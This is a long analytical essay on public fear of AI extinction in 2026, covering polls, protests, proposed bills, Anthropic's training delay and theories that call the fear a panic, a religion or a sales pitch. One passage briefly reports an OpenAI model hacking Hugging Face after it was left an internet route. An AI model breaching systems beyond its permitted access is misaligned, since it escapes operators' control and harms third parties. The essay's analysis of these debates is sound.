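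Most of the evidence on how lawmakers spend their time consists of laws and proposals. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present harms but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues cite both as evidence that politicians had not neglected present harms. More recently, Senator Markey's office has published an agenda of AI bills whose six headings cover workers, children's privacy, civil rights, health care, data centres and the distribution of AI's wealth, but not extinction.

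The best example for those who think talk of doomsday distracts from present harms is the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, which focused on existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues consider this natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits focus more on global warming than on local air pollution. That explains the choice, but the ministers still spent most of their time on one kind of risk.

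A list of laws cannot show whether lawmakers neglected anything. A legislature may pass a weak law on deepfakes because its members and staff spent most of the year on something else. To find out, researchers would have to count hearings, staff and amendments on each subject before and after 2023, and compare legislatures that heard many warnings of extinction with similar ones that heard few. Without such a comparison, the claim that these warnings take lawmakers' time away from present harms is plausible but unproven. Critics can make this claim without dismissing the distant future. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously but think that extreme positions about superintelligence undermine effective governance.

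Ball warns that frightening stories can distract people from who is responsible for a harm, an effect that none of these figures would show. Many journalists wrote that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue" when it hacked Hugging Face. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, describes it as a security failure. The model was running without its normal safeguards against hacking, engineers had accidentally left it a route to the internet, and the operators could have switched it off if they had been paying attention. A reader who pictures a machine breaking free may never ask why the company gave it internet access. But people can fear extinction and still hold companies responsible, as Coxon did.

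## What do people and governments do with the fear?

Many people who expect an AI catastrophe still use AI. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025, 53 percent of Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, while 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) presents these figures together and describes a hypothetical reader who sees Hubinger's estimate, mentions it to whoever is in the room, and within the hour asks a chatbot to draft an email.

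Many adults probably both use AI and fear it. By mid-2026, 79 percent of the adults in Annenberg's survey had used AI in the past month. If 53 percent still thought AI likely to destroy humanity, the two shares add up to 132 percent, so at least 32 percent of adults belonged to both groups.

The number of people who have done anything about AI remains tiny compared with the number who tell pollsters they are afraid of it. The blog SmarterArticles argues that a fear this common should have produced boycotts, a bloc of single-issue voters and petitions with more than ten million signatures, but that in the weeks after Coxon's resignation "Nothing happened." That conclusion was premature. The blog published it on 12 October, before the larger protests and most of that autumn's bills, and its main measure of public inaction was a march held six months before the alarm.

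### Why does the fear change so little?

Some people may push the thought of an AI takeover away. According to terror management theory, which psychologists developed from the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker, reminders of death make people cling to the beliefs they live by, which can stop them thinking clearly about the threat. In one experiment, judges who had just answered two questions about their own death set bail about nine times higher than other judges did for the same minor offence. But researchers have had trouble replicating several of the theory's main findings, and a judge's severity is weak evidence of why someone ignores a warning about AI. The huge audience for Coxon's post is also evidence against avoidance, although those readers may have stopped thinking about it soon afterwards.

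Others may feel helpless. Rob Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, addresses readers who fear a catastrophe "yet feel powerless to make a difference". He works at 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to reduce such risks. If helplessness holds people back, we would expect them to be more active when they can influence a decision about to be made nearby. The local fights over data centres fit that prediction, but self-interest could also explain them, since the neighbours worry about their own water and electricity bills.

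The poll answers may also be shallow, and Rethink Priorities warned of "pseudo-opinions". In support of this view, SmarterArticles cites a March 2026 Gallup survey on sixteen domestic problems, which did not include AI. Healthcare came top, with 61 percent worried a great deal. However, Gallup chose the list, so respondents could not pick AI. Wiblin's version is more plausible. He writes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue is not yet extremely important to them. People can sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity and still worry more about everyday problems such as rent.

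Finally, using a chatbot is less inconsistent with the fear than it looks. Even Hubinger works for a company that makes chatbots, and he is not worried about present models. Someone who fears a future superintelligence has no particular reason to fear today's email assistant, and one customer who gives it up will not slow the company down. In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), a couple in Melbourne plan their garden while lethal fallout drifts towards them, which is reasonable because nothing they do can stop it. People who fear AI are in a different position because governments could still act. Resignation is therefore a better explanation for using chatbots than for not writing to legislators, since a letter takes a few minutes and could matter if enough people sent one.

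Low priority is the explanation with the most evidence, because Rethink Priorities measured it directly in 2023 and found that few Americans worried a lot about AI. The evidence for the other explanations is indirect.

### Distress and private plans

For some people, the fear brought both distress and action. Two days after Coxon's post, Jess Craven (2026) told readers of her newsletter for American activists, *Chop Wood, Carry Water 9/10*, that an article about the possible end of humanity "sent me into a spin". In the same passage she complained that Congress seemed paralysed, and the newsletter included things readers could do about it.

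In *Who Owns the Machines?*, the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) recalls a text from his father-in-law, a doctor at an American public hospital, asking whether he had heard how scared everyone there was. Duncan thinks a rogue superintelligence is the wrong thing to fear, and worries more about cheap AI-powered hacking. But he titles the last section of his essay "So, should she have kids?" Coxon told the BBC that some of his colleagues were quietly making contingency plans and had looked at rural property.

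AI can distress people by threatening their sense of purpose, even if nobody is in danger. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman (2026) quotes mathematicians reacting to OpenAI's publication of solutions to hundreds of open problems. One of them, the Fields Medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin, wrote, "The shock is immense. I am paralyzed." A machine had become very good at the work he had devoted his life to.

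These are anecdotes, mostly about people who follow AI closely or work with it, and they do not show how common such distress is or whether anyone has given up a degree, spent their savings or decided against having a child because of AI. Even if researchers measured a change in behaviour, its cause would be hard to identify. A student who abandons programming is more likely to fear unemployment than extinction, and a couple who put off having children may cite AI, the climate and housing prices together.

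### Who marches, and against what?

On 28 February 2026, just over 300 people marched through London from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta. They wanted the heads of AI companies to support a pause in developing the most advanced systems. PauseAI (2026), the campaign group that organised the march with several others, called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. In the same period, a petition against a single data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Elsewhere in the United States, officials had to move some meetings about data centres outdoors because so many residents came.

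This comparison understates the fear among PauseAI's supporters, because signing a petition takes a minute and marching takes most of a day. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Tom Foot, 2026) reported in September that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI's British branch within days, which is a better counterpart to the Pennsylvania petition. Opponents of a data centre also know which officials will decide, and roughly when. A global pause would need several governments to agree, so people may stay at home because they doubt the march will work.

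The crowded meetings suggest that a visible local project can bring out people who would not travel to a march about superintelligence. Anger may be part of the reason. The Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran a trial with 3,467 British adults and found that anger was the only emotion that predicted whether people would act.

Many people who protest against AI do so for reasons other than fear of extinction. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* quotes a speaker at the February march who listed the crowd's concerns as "safety, ethics, labor, democracy, art, human dignity". Pull the Plug, which co-organised the march, campaigns against the harms of AI products already in use.

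The American walkout of 20 October involved a similar mixture of concerns. The organisers used the fear of extinction to recruit, and Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the page that invites people to join, displays Hubinger's estimate. It also lists a nurses' union, the Women's March and Food & Water Watch among the partners. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) describes signs about political power and water, which read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

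Pull The Plug and Extinction Rebellion, a climate group that took its name from the ecological crisis, organised a march in London on 5 December. Pull The Plug's invitation, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage as complaints, but doesn't mention extinction. Giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg led the procession, according to Jordan Mills (2026) in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.

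The figures below also draw on two other reports. James Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026) covers a protest nine days after Coxon's post, and CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* covers PauseAI UK's march in November.

| Date | Place | Turnout | Main target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London | 2 | Advanced AI | Foot |
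| 28 February 2026 | London | More than 300 | Advanced AI and present harms | PauseAI |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | About two dozen | The AI race | Torrez |
| 20 October 2026 | San Francisco, one of 50 cities and campuses | About two dozen | Rapid AI development, big technology companies, data centres | KQED |
| 21 November 2026 | London | Nearly 1,000 | Advanced AI | CiudadCCS |
| 5 December 2026 | London | Hundreds | Present harms and data centres | Mills |

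The alarm in September did not bring large crowds onto the streets of San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. In London, turnout at PauseAI UK's marches roughly tripled between February and November, from 300 to nearly 1,000. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a scenario in which the group's protests double in size every seven months until a million people march on Westminster. At that pace, turnout would reach a million in late 2032. Turnout grew faster than that between February and November, but two marches are too few to establish a trend, especially with a worldwide alarm between them.

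### What reached Congress and the companies

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their plan to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, so the alarm that followed cannot have inspired it, though it gave the plan a much larger audience. They introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. According to SmarterArticles, the bill would outlaw superintelligence, pause the development of the most advanced AI, and impose penalties modelled on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons. No other American bill responds so directly to the fear of takeover and extinction. Congress has not passed it.

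Other politicians asked for less. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. President Trump said on 11 September that he had no concerns about extinction but worried about what would happen if America failed to win at AI, and he later called the fear of extinction a hoax. Vinge had expected this kind of worry about losing to keep the work going.

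By early December, members of Congress had made three more proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of it would not take effect for 18 months. A regulator with these powers could guard against both a takeover and people misusing AI, so support for the bills does not show which danger a legislator has in mind.

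Candidates in the November midterm elections mostly talked about issues other than an AI takeover. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), described candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Democrats won both houses. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), Transformer judged that AI had probably decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Any such law would still need Trump's signature.

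The fear of extinction thus shaped the proposals in Congress more than it shaped the congressional election campaigns. If one of the stronger bills passes, it may well be because people angry about electricity prices supported a text shaped by people who fear superintelligence.

Anthropic came under pressure from a different coalition. On 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) gives the main complaint, that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected that in February it had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Because the signatories included accelerationists,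 who want AI to advance faster, as well as safety researchers, the total is better evidence of distrust of Anthropic than of fear of extinction.

Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The decision followed his September essay, which Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each publicly endorsed, according to SmarterArticles. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the delay was due to fear, to the critics or to concern for its reputation after the share sale.

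The delay was a small version of what PauseAI's marchers had demanded in February. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters wrote AI 2027, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

### Should people panic?

Bregman published his essay on 11 November. For years he had believed the critics who called AI a bubble, but he changed his mind after comparing their forecasts with those of the people they mocked. The engineer Dan Luu had checked 26 predictions by the AI critic Ed Zitron and found all but one wrong. Kokotajlo, by contrast, wrote in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots. Bregman also cites Anthropic's own figures, according to which its AI led 1 percent of the company's AI research tasks in March 2026 and 26 percent in August. He concludes that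 the world is five months ahead of AI 2027, the scenario that ends with an AI killing most of humanity in 2030.

If someone has forecast AI capabilities well, that is a reason to take their next capability forecast seriously. It is weaker evidence that they are right about whether AI will kill people, because nobody has a record of forecasting that yet. One unlucky critic and one successful forecaster are also a small sample of the two camps.

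Bregman ends a video version of his essay by telling viewers to call their representatives, join protests, donate to AI safety organisations and talk to people. In *Do we really need to panic about AI?*, Kevin Foster (2026) finds this "ludicrous" after a warning that billions may die. He compares it with the German and Italian anarchists who took up arms against fascism in Spain, and asks why people who truly expected armageddon would not be burning down the AI companies' headquarters. He argues that Bregman's remedies make sense only if the danger is much smaller than Bregman says, or if Bregman has given up hope of stopping it. Foster says he lacks the knowledge to judge whether armageddon is coming, and he is more afraid of hacking, failing infrastructure and lost jobs.

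Foster assumes that a response should be as extreme as the danger. But a sensible person chooses a response for what it is likely to achieve, and arson would be a poor choice even if Bregman's warning were entirely true. It would endanger people, leave copies of the models and the knowledge of how to build them intact elsewhere, and turn the public against the cause.

One phone call achieves little, but Wiblin explains how a large number of calls might work. Only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence, and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of extremely complex machines, so he thinks the American government could stop the race with little difficulty if this were its top priority. Politicians also fear being blamed for a disaster they were warned about.

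Bregman's title has added to the confusion, because he wants people to be worried enough to do some ordinary political work, not to act hastily. He had already argued this in *Tempering the power of the machine*, in the Otago Daily Times, where he gave two precedents for a mass movement against the AI race, the protests against nuclear weapons and the campaign that persuaded Congress to ban alcohol. The second is an awkward model, because America repealed the ban after thirteen years.

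Foster's objection is stronger on timing. If AI 2027 is roughly right, a million people marching on Westminster in late 2032 would be more than two years too late. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act tomorrow, most of its measures would not start until mid-2028. The temperance campaigners Bregman admires needed decades to get their amendment.

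## Is the fear a panic, a religion or a sales pitch?

Bregman and Foster disagreed about what frightened people should do, but other writers think the fear needs explaining more than it needs acting on. Nine days after Coxon's post, Pitcher (2026) suggested in *AI alarmism is all too human* that the fear was a panic, a religion and a sales pitch. He called the alarm "a toxic mixture of eschatological hysteria and Luddism" and wrote that whenever AI drops out of the news, somebody from the industry says it will kill everyone, because the attention brings in investment.

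All three are debunking explanations, which present the cause of a belief as a reason to doubt it. None of them depends on what an AI system can do. A debunking explanation can succeed, but showing that a belief has a cause is not enough, because true beliefs have causes too.

### The five criteria of a moral panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen developed the idea of a moral panic in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted to two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers, after disturbances at seaside towns. In a moral panic, the public becomes alarmed out of proportion to the threat and blames a particular group, whom Cohen called folk devils. Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda later proposed five criteria for a moral panic: concern, hostility, consensus, disproportion and volatility (Garland 2008, *On the concept of moral panic*).

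The alarm of 2026 clearly meets the first criterion. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of Americans said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

Hostility is less clear, because it requires a folk devil. Goode (2008), in *Moral Panics and Disproportionality*, finds it hard to imagine a moral panic without one. He therefore rejects Cohen's comparison of panics with natural disasters, since people don't blame earthquakes on deviants. A future superintelligence is more like an earthquake than a Rocker, because people who fear it seldom accuse it of immorality. AI companies are better candidates, and 74 percent of Americans have little or no trust in their leaders. But Garland says panics usually target marginal outsiders, and these leaders are rich, powerful and among those raising the alarm.

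There was no consensus either. Trump called the fear of extinction a hoax, and liberals were much more likely than conservatives to be concerned. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, thinks elites are obsessed with the end of the world while most people have bigger problems, which fits the low priority Americans gave extinction when they had to choose between dangers. But this disagreement does not rule out a moral panic. Garland calls the British outcry over teenage shootings in 2007 a classic case, even though politicians disagreed about what the killings meant. He suspects that unanimous reactions are becoming rare.

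The September alarm was volatile, spreading around the world in only a few days, but the fear itself has lasted longer. Forty-six percent of Americans were already concerned about extinction in April 2023, and members of Congress were still drafting bills three months after Coxon resigned.

Garland would add two criteria to the standard list. People in a moral panic search their consciences, and they treat the problem as a symptom of something larger. The autumn's protesters treated AI as such a symptom when they marched against it with signs about water and the power of technology companies.

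### Out of proportion to what?

Whether the fear counts as a panic depends on whether it is out of proportion to the threat, because a justified public alarm could meet all the other criteria. Sociologists can often show that a reaction is disproportionate by comparing it with figures. During the outcry of 2007, for example, British police statistics showed that murders and gun crime were falling.

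Goode makes a similar comparison for LSD. In 1966 the head of a New Jersey drug commission called it the country's greatest threat, more dangerous than the Vietnam War. The next year, the journal *Science* published a weak study that seemed to show LSD damaged chromosomes, and the claim spread across the country. A careful refutation in 1971 received far less attention. Alcohol did at least as much harm but caused much less outrage.

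Critics of the theory have argued that nobody can measure whether concern is out of proportion to danger, because the two have no common scale. The same critics maintained that the concern about LSD was a rational response to the threat. Goode replies that these claims contradict each other, because calling the concern rational requires comparing it with the danger.

His reply also applies to people who call the fear of AI a panic. They are saying that the danger is smaller than the fear implies, so they need an estimate of the danger. The same posts, headlines and marches could be mild or excessive, depending on that estimate. If Hubinger is right that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing all eight billion people within a decade, the expected number of deaths is 800 million, and the public reaction has been remarkably mild. If the chance is one in a million, the expected number is 8,000,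 and a worldwide alarm looks excessive.

*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) uses "technopanic" to mean an intense reaction to a new technology. Its examples of extreme rhetoric include Yudkowsky's proposal, published in *Time* in 2023, that countries enforcing a worldwide halt should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Most people would find that monstrous if the data centre posed no special danger, but Yudkowsky believes the alternative is the death of everyone on Earth. His proposal follows fairly directly from that belief, so anyone who thinks he has lost all sense of proportion has to argue against the belief itself.

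Goode suggests looking for indirect signs of disproportion: atrocity stories that turn out to be false, overheated language, rare outcomes presented as typical, and activists who attach their own causes to the alarm. Several of these appeared in 2026. Headlines combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline, and groups with many different complaints joined the October walkout. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also count religious language, references to *The Terminator* and calls for sweeping regulation as signs.

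Such signs show that people are talking carelessly, but people also talk carelessly about real dangers. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues accept that calling a reaction a technopanic does not make the technology harmless, and Goode says much the same about activities that cause moral panics. Garland warns against attributing too much to panic and too little to reasonable responses to a real problem, but admits the two are often hard to separate.

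### Covid and earlier ends of the world

Some critics judge the danger by looking at previous alarms. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, compares the alarm over AI with the one over Covid and argues against rushed regulation. He regards AI as a tool with many separate uses, and thinks existing laws, with some changes, can deal with any threat from it. He notes that Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, had both recently defended existing law. But in the post he quotes, Khan also writes that officials "can and must pursue any new efforts" while they enforce existing law.

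Other writers have developed the comparison with Covid. Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* argues that governments stop learning from their mistakes when they act to prevent a catastrophe. It says officials can call their failures necessary, make others bear the consequences and use security to justify secrecy. A *No sacred cows* column in The Spectator complains that experts who want to oversee AI managed the pandemic badly.

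These are serious objections to emergency powers, but they concern how to respond to a danger, not whether it exists. Someone can believe that governments handled Covid terribly and still accept that the virus was deadly. People who worried about it in February 2020 were right. RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) criticises a writer who had cited those early weeks as a reason to take AI more seriously. The existing law that Lind trusts is also better suited to ordinary harms than to extinction, because courts usually act after the damage, and after extinction nobody could sue.

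*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, makes the bluntest version of the historical argument, calling AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. In 1964 an American magazine announced an age of famine, and an age of obesity followed. In the early 1970s some writers thought four billion people were too many for the planet, which now has eight billion. The paper also cites a pundit who predicted in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, whereas Covid killed seven million in three years. That is an odd example of a false alarm, because the pundit had warned of a deadly pandemic just before one arrived.

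Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) has a similar list, which includes nuclear war, pollution and global warming. But it says each prediction has its own reasoning and deserves separate evaluation. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* points out that humans have never gone extinct, and concludes that any estimate of the danger should start from zero.

People could only ever observe a record in which every prediction of human extinction had failed, because nobody would have survived a correct one. This record is some evidence about lesser disasters, since a famine that killed half of humanity would have left witnesses. It is weaker evidence about a technology that did not exist when people made the earlier predictions.

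Tyler Austin Harper, who studies the history of Western fears of extinction, gives the most detailed account of an earlier alarm. *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (Harper, 2024) describes the 1920s, when people had just lived through a pandemic, a world war and startling technological change. In 1924, Winston Churchill warned in an essay called "Shall We All Commit Suicide?" that humanity now had the tools to exterminate itself. A year later, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote that if people learned to use the forces inside the atom, only divine intervention could save them. Machines caused alarm too. After the play *R.U.R.* opened in Tokyo in 1923, the biology professor Makoto Nishimura took its warning so seriously that he set out to build benevolent robots.

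Harper calls such episodes "elite panics" because prominent people create and spread them when social change threatens their position. In today's case, he means politicians, executives and technologists. He also thinks people are bad at forecasting doom, and cites predictions from the 1920s, 1960s and 1980s that machines would replace human labour.

But he writes that today's fears may have a basis, and notes that some earlier alarms, such as those over nuclear weapons, had real causes. He calls for ambitious government programmes and international cooperation on AI. He objects to fatalism, the conviction that people are too selfish and violent to save themselves. Less than a year after Churchill's essay, governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons. By his standard, Coxon was not in a panic, since he resigned in the hope of changing what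 companies do.

Robbins goes back further, to England in 1009, when King Æthelred ordered three days of national prayer against an invading Viking army. By 1014 the king had fled to Normandy and the Archbishop of York was preaching that the world was nearing its end. The world didn't end, but the danger from the Vikings was real, and they burned Oxford.

### Is the singularity a religious idea?

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci compared writing about the singularity with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, including 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation, and found four features in both. He called the movement that grew out of popular science books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec "Apocalyptic AI".

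| Feature | Jewish and Christian apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| A divided world | Good against evil | Mind against body, machine against biology |
| Alienation | The faithful suffer under their oppressors | People learn slowly and die |
| A new world | God creates a perfect world | Intelligent machines spread across the universe |
| New bodies | The righteous rise in purified bodies | People upload their minds into machines |

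Even the order of events is similar. In Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the final destruction and the New Jerusalem. Moravec and Kurzweil expect technology to create a paradise on Earth before machine intelligence replaces biological life. Neither presents this as religion, which makes the resemblance more striking.

However, Geraci was mostly describing hope. His believers look forward to the end of the present world because they expect something better to follow. In the story Yudkowsky and Soares tell, everyone dies, and there is no new world and no new bodies. The parallels are strong evidence that religious patterns shaped Kurzweil's singularity, but much weaker evidence that those patterns produced the fear of extinction.

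In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) tries to cover the fear as well, with a six-stage sequence: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, technologists perform the rescue by making superintelligence share human values. Thelot concludes from the resemblance that the warnings matter less for policy and are more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

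Thelot gets all six stages only by joining the optimists' utopia to the pessimists' catastrophe, although many pessimists expect no utopia. The pattern is also very broad. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last moment. Astronomers' warning about a real asteroid on course for Earth would fit the sequence just as well, and it would matter a great deal for policy.

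To study the people who hold these beliefs, the anthropologist Beth Singler attended a two-day conference at a British university in March 2016, where a student philosophical society discussed transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Between 50 and 60 people came on the busier day, and men outnumbered women by about four to one. One speaker said there was a strong ethical imperative to eliminate suffering, and told the young academics that writing journal articles was not enough. Others described the Earth as disposable. In a small discussion group, Singler suggested that the society's search for an ultimate ground of goodness sounded like talk about God, and the members firmly denied it.

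She found despair on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality that Yudkowsky founded. In a 2016 survey, 84 percent of those who answered the question on religion held no religious views. A member called Roko argued in 2010 that a future superintelligence, built to do as much good as possible, might punish everyone who knew it could exist but didn't help create it. It might even torment simulated copies of people who had already died. Yudkowsky banned the topic and said the post had done some readers "actual psychological damage". Members themselves noticed how much his post resembled Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible penalty for unbelief is infinite. Some said they had first heard the idea in Sunday school.

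Singler concludes that anxiety underlies both the hope and the despair. The conference speakers were hopeful about the future partly because they found the present unbearable. She also observes that a prophecy is a moral judgement on the present and a call to action, so asking only whether it came true misses much of its meaning.

Her fieldwork is good evidence that atheists can reproduce religious patterns without noticing. But it covers one conference and one unusual forum, and most Americans who worry about AI have probably never visited either. Roko's idea is also nearly the opposite of a fear of extinction, since it gives people a reason to build the machine.

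Recent work has turned from believers to the people they listen to. In *Prophetic memory*, Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026) read posts, books and interviews by prominent figures in the AI debate much as biblical scholars read scripture. They argue that these "AI prophets" unconsciously imitate the prophets of the Hebrew Bible, who appeared in times of crisis and spoke of both doom and salvation. The historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning that AI could turn the universe into "a realm of utter darkness" resembles Jeremiah's vision of the heavens without light. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in 2022 that people would cure all diseases and colonise space, but in 2023 he signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

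Some of the evidence that Lagerkvist and colleagues offer would fit almost anyone. They treat Altman's habit of saying what "we'll see in the coming years" as prophetic speech, though they admit that the phrase may sound commonplace and say that the speaker's authority makes the difference. When Harari denies being a prophet, they point out that the biblical prophet Amos denied it too. If both claiming and denying the role count as signs of prophecy, it is hard to see what a prominent person could say about the future that would count against their theory. They also chose statements that suited a close reading, not a representative sample.

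They also leave open whether the predictions are true. In the Hebrew Bible, one mark of a false prophet was that his predictions failed, and Lagerkvist and colleagues end by saying that only events will reveal the true AI prophets.

### What companies gain from doomsday

At the launch of Tesla's Cybertruck in November 2023, Musk joked that the apocalypse could come at any moment and that his company had "the finest in Apocalypse technology". Lagerkvist and colleagues use the joke to show that people can profit from the idea of the end of the world. Garland describes an older attempt to profit from public alarm. Producers of acid house music tried to start a moral panic about the drug ecstasy because the outrage would give them free publicity.

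Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) applies this idea to AI in the business magazine Fortune. In the socialist magazine Jacobin, *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, likewise thinks apocalyptic ideas serve the industry's need for capital.

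In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, the philosopher Michael LaBossiere (2026) details how companies and politicians could gain from the fear. He says frightened governments may pass rules that rich companies can afford to follow and new competitors cannot. Politicians can take credit for preventing doomsday while ignoring the companies' present misdeeds. Such talk also advertises the product, because AI powerful enough to kill everyone would seem able to replace much of a workforce. Companies can present themselves as the responsible developers who must build AI before a worse rival does. American companies can name China as that rival and ask for defence contracts.

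These are reasons a company might have, and LaBossiere does not show that any company acted on them. He suspects that the warnings are a rhetorical move, but he also worries that the risk is real. He considers three possibilities. The people who warn may be lying, though the warning could still be true. They may be right, in which case someone should stop them, as a community would stop a neighbour whose project might blow up the street. Or they may sincerely believe something false, and LaBossiere thinks they should still be stopped, because others do not know that the threat is empty. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* draws the same conclusion in its title, so if the warnings are a sales pitch, they have persuaded some of their audience to oppose the product.

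Ball's version of the argument works even if everyone is sincere, and in September he had granted that Coxon and Hubinger seemed to be. *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, his October essay, argues that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate. For years it cultivated a myth of extremely clever men making things that ordinary people cannot understand, helped by a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and a public unused to questioning technologists. The industry now seems to believe this myth, which implies that an invention only geniuses could build must be uniquely dangerous, and that only they can judge how dangerous it is. Ball thinks critics should therefore challenge this framing instead of arguing about probabilities.

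Ball has a good point about the interviews. He notes that when CNN asked Coxon how AI might kill everyone, Coxon pointed to the hack by OpenAI's model, which anyone could have read about. Few journalists asked how Hubinger had arrived at 10 percent. But critics cannot avoid probabilities altogether, since anyone who says the industry's story is exaggerated is judging how likely it is.

The resignations count against the simplest version of the theory, that the warnings are advertisements. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. People who give up a salary to criticise a product are unlikely to be selling it, though they may have come to share their employer's high opinion of its power.

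The warnings also predate the AI industry. Butler was not selling machines when he wrote in 1863, Wiener was not raising money from investors in 1960, and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* the year before OpenAI was founded. The industry may have amplified the fear and profited from it, but it did not invent it. Outsiders have interests too. Yudkowsky and Soares work for an institute that depends on donations, and frightened people may be more willing to give.

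Companies' response to regulation is a better test, because a company that wanted its warnings to lead to rules would support those rules. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the California bill on catastrophic risks that Newsom vetoed. The bill applied only to the largest models, so it would have burdened established companies more than newcomers. Their opposition fits LaBossiere's view that companies like rules that keep competitors out and dislike the rest. But it also shows that public fear can harm their interests. The bill from Sanders and Casar would outlaw what the leading companies are trying to build. Executives may have assumed that Congress would never pass such a law, in which case they could benefit from the publicity at little risk.

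Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) offers a way around this difficulty by arguing that the threat of apocalypse misdirects regulation as well as opposition. This could be true of a weak law that lets companies carry on, but it is hard to see how it could be true of a ban.

### When a belief's origin counts against it

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that he worked out the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. A dream is a poor source of chemistry, but later experiments confirmed the ring structure. Thelot commits the fallacy by concluding that the warnings are unimportant for policy because they follow an ancient pattern.

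However, the origin of a belief sometimes matters. Suppose someone believes it is 20 degrees outside because her thermometer reads 20, then learns that the needle has been stuck there for years. She would have held the belief whatever the weather, so she no longer has a reason to hold it. It may still happen to be 20 degrees, and a working thermometer could restore her belief.

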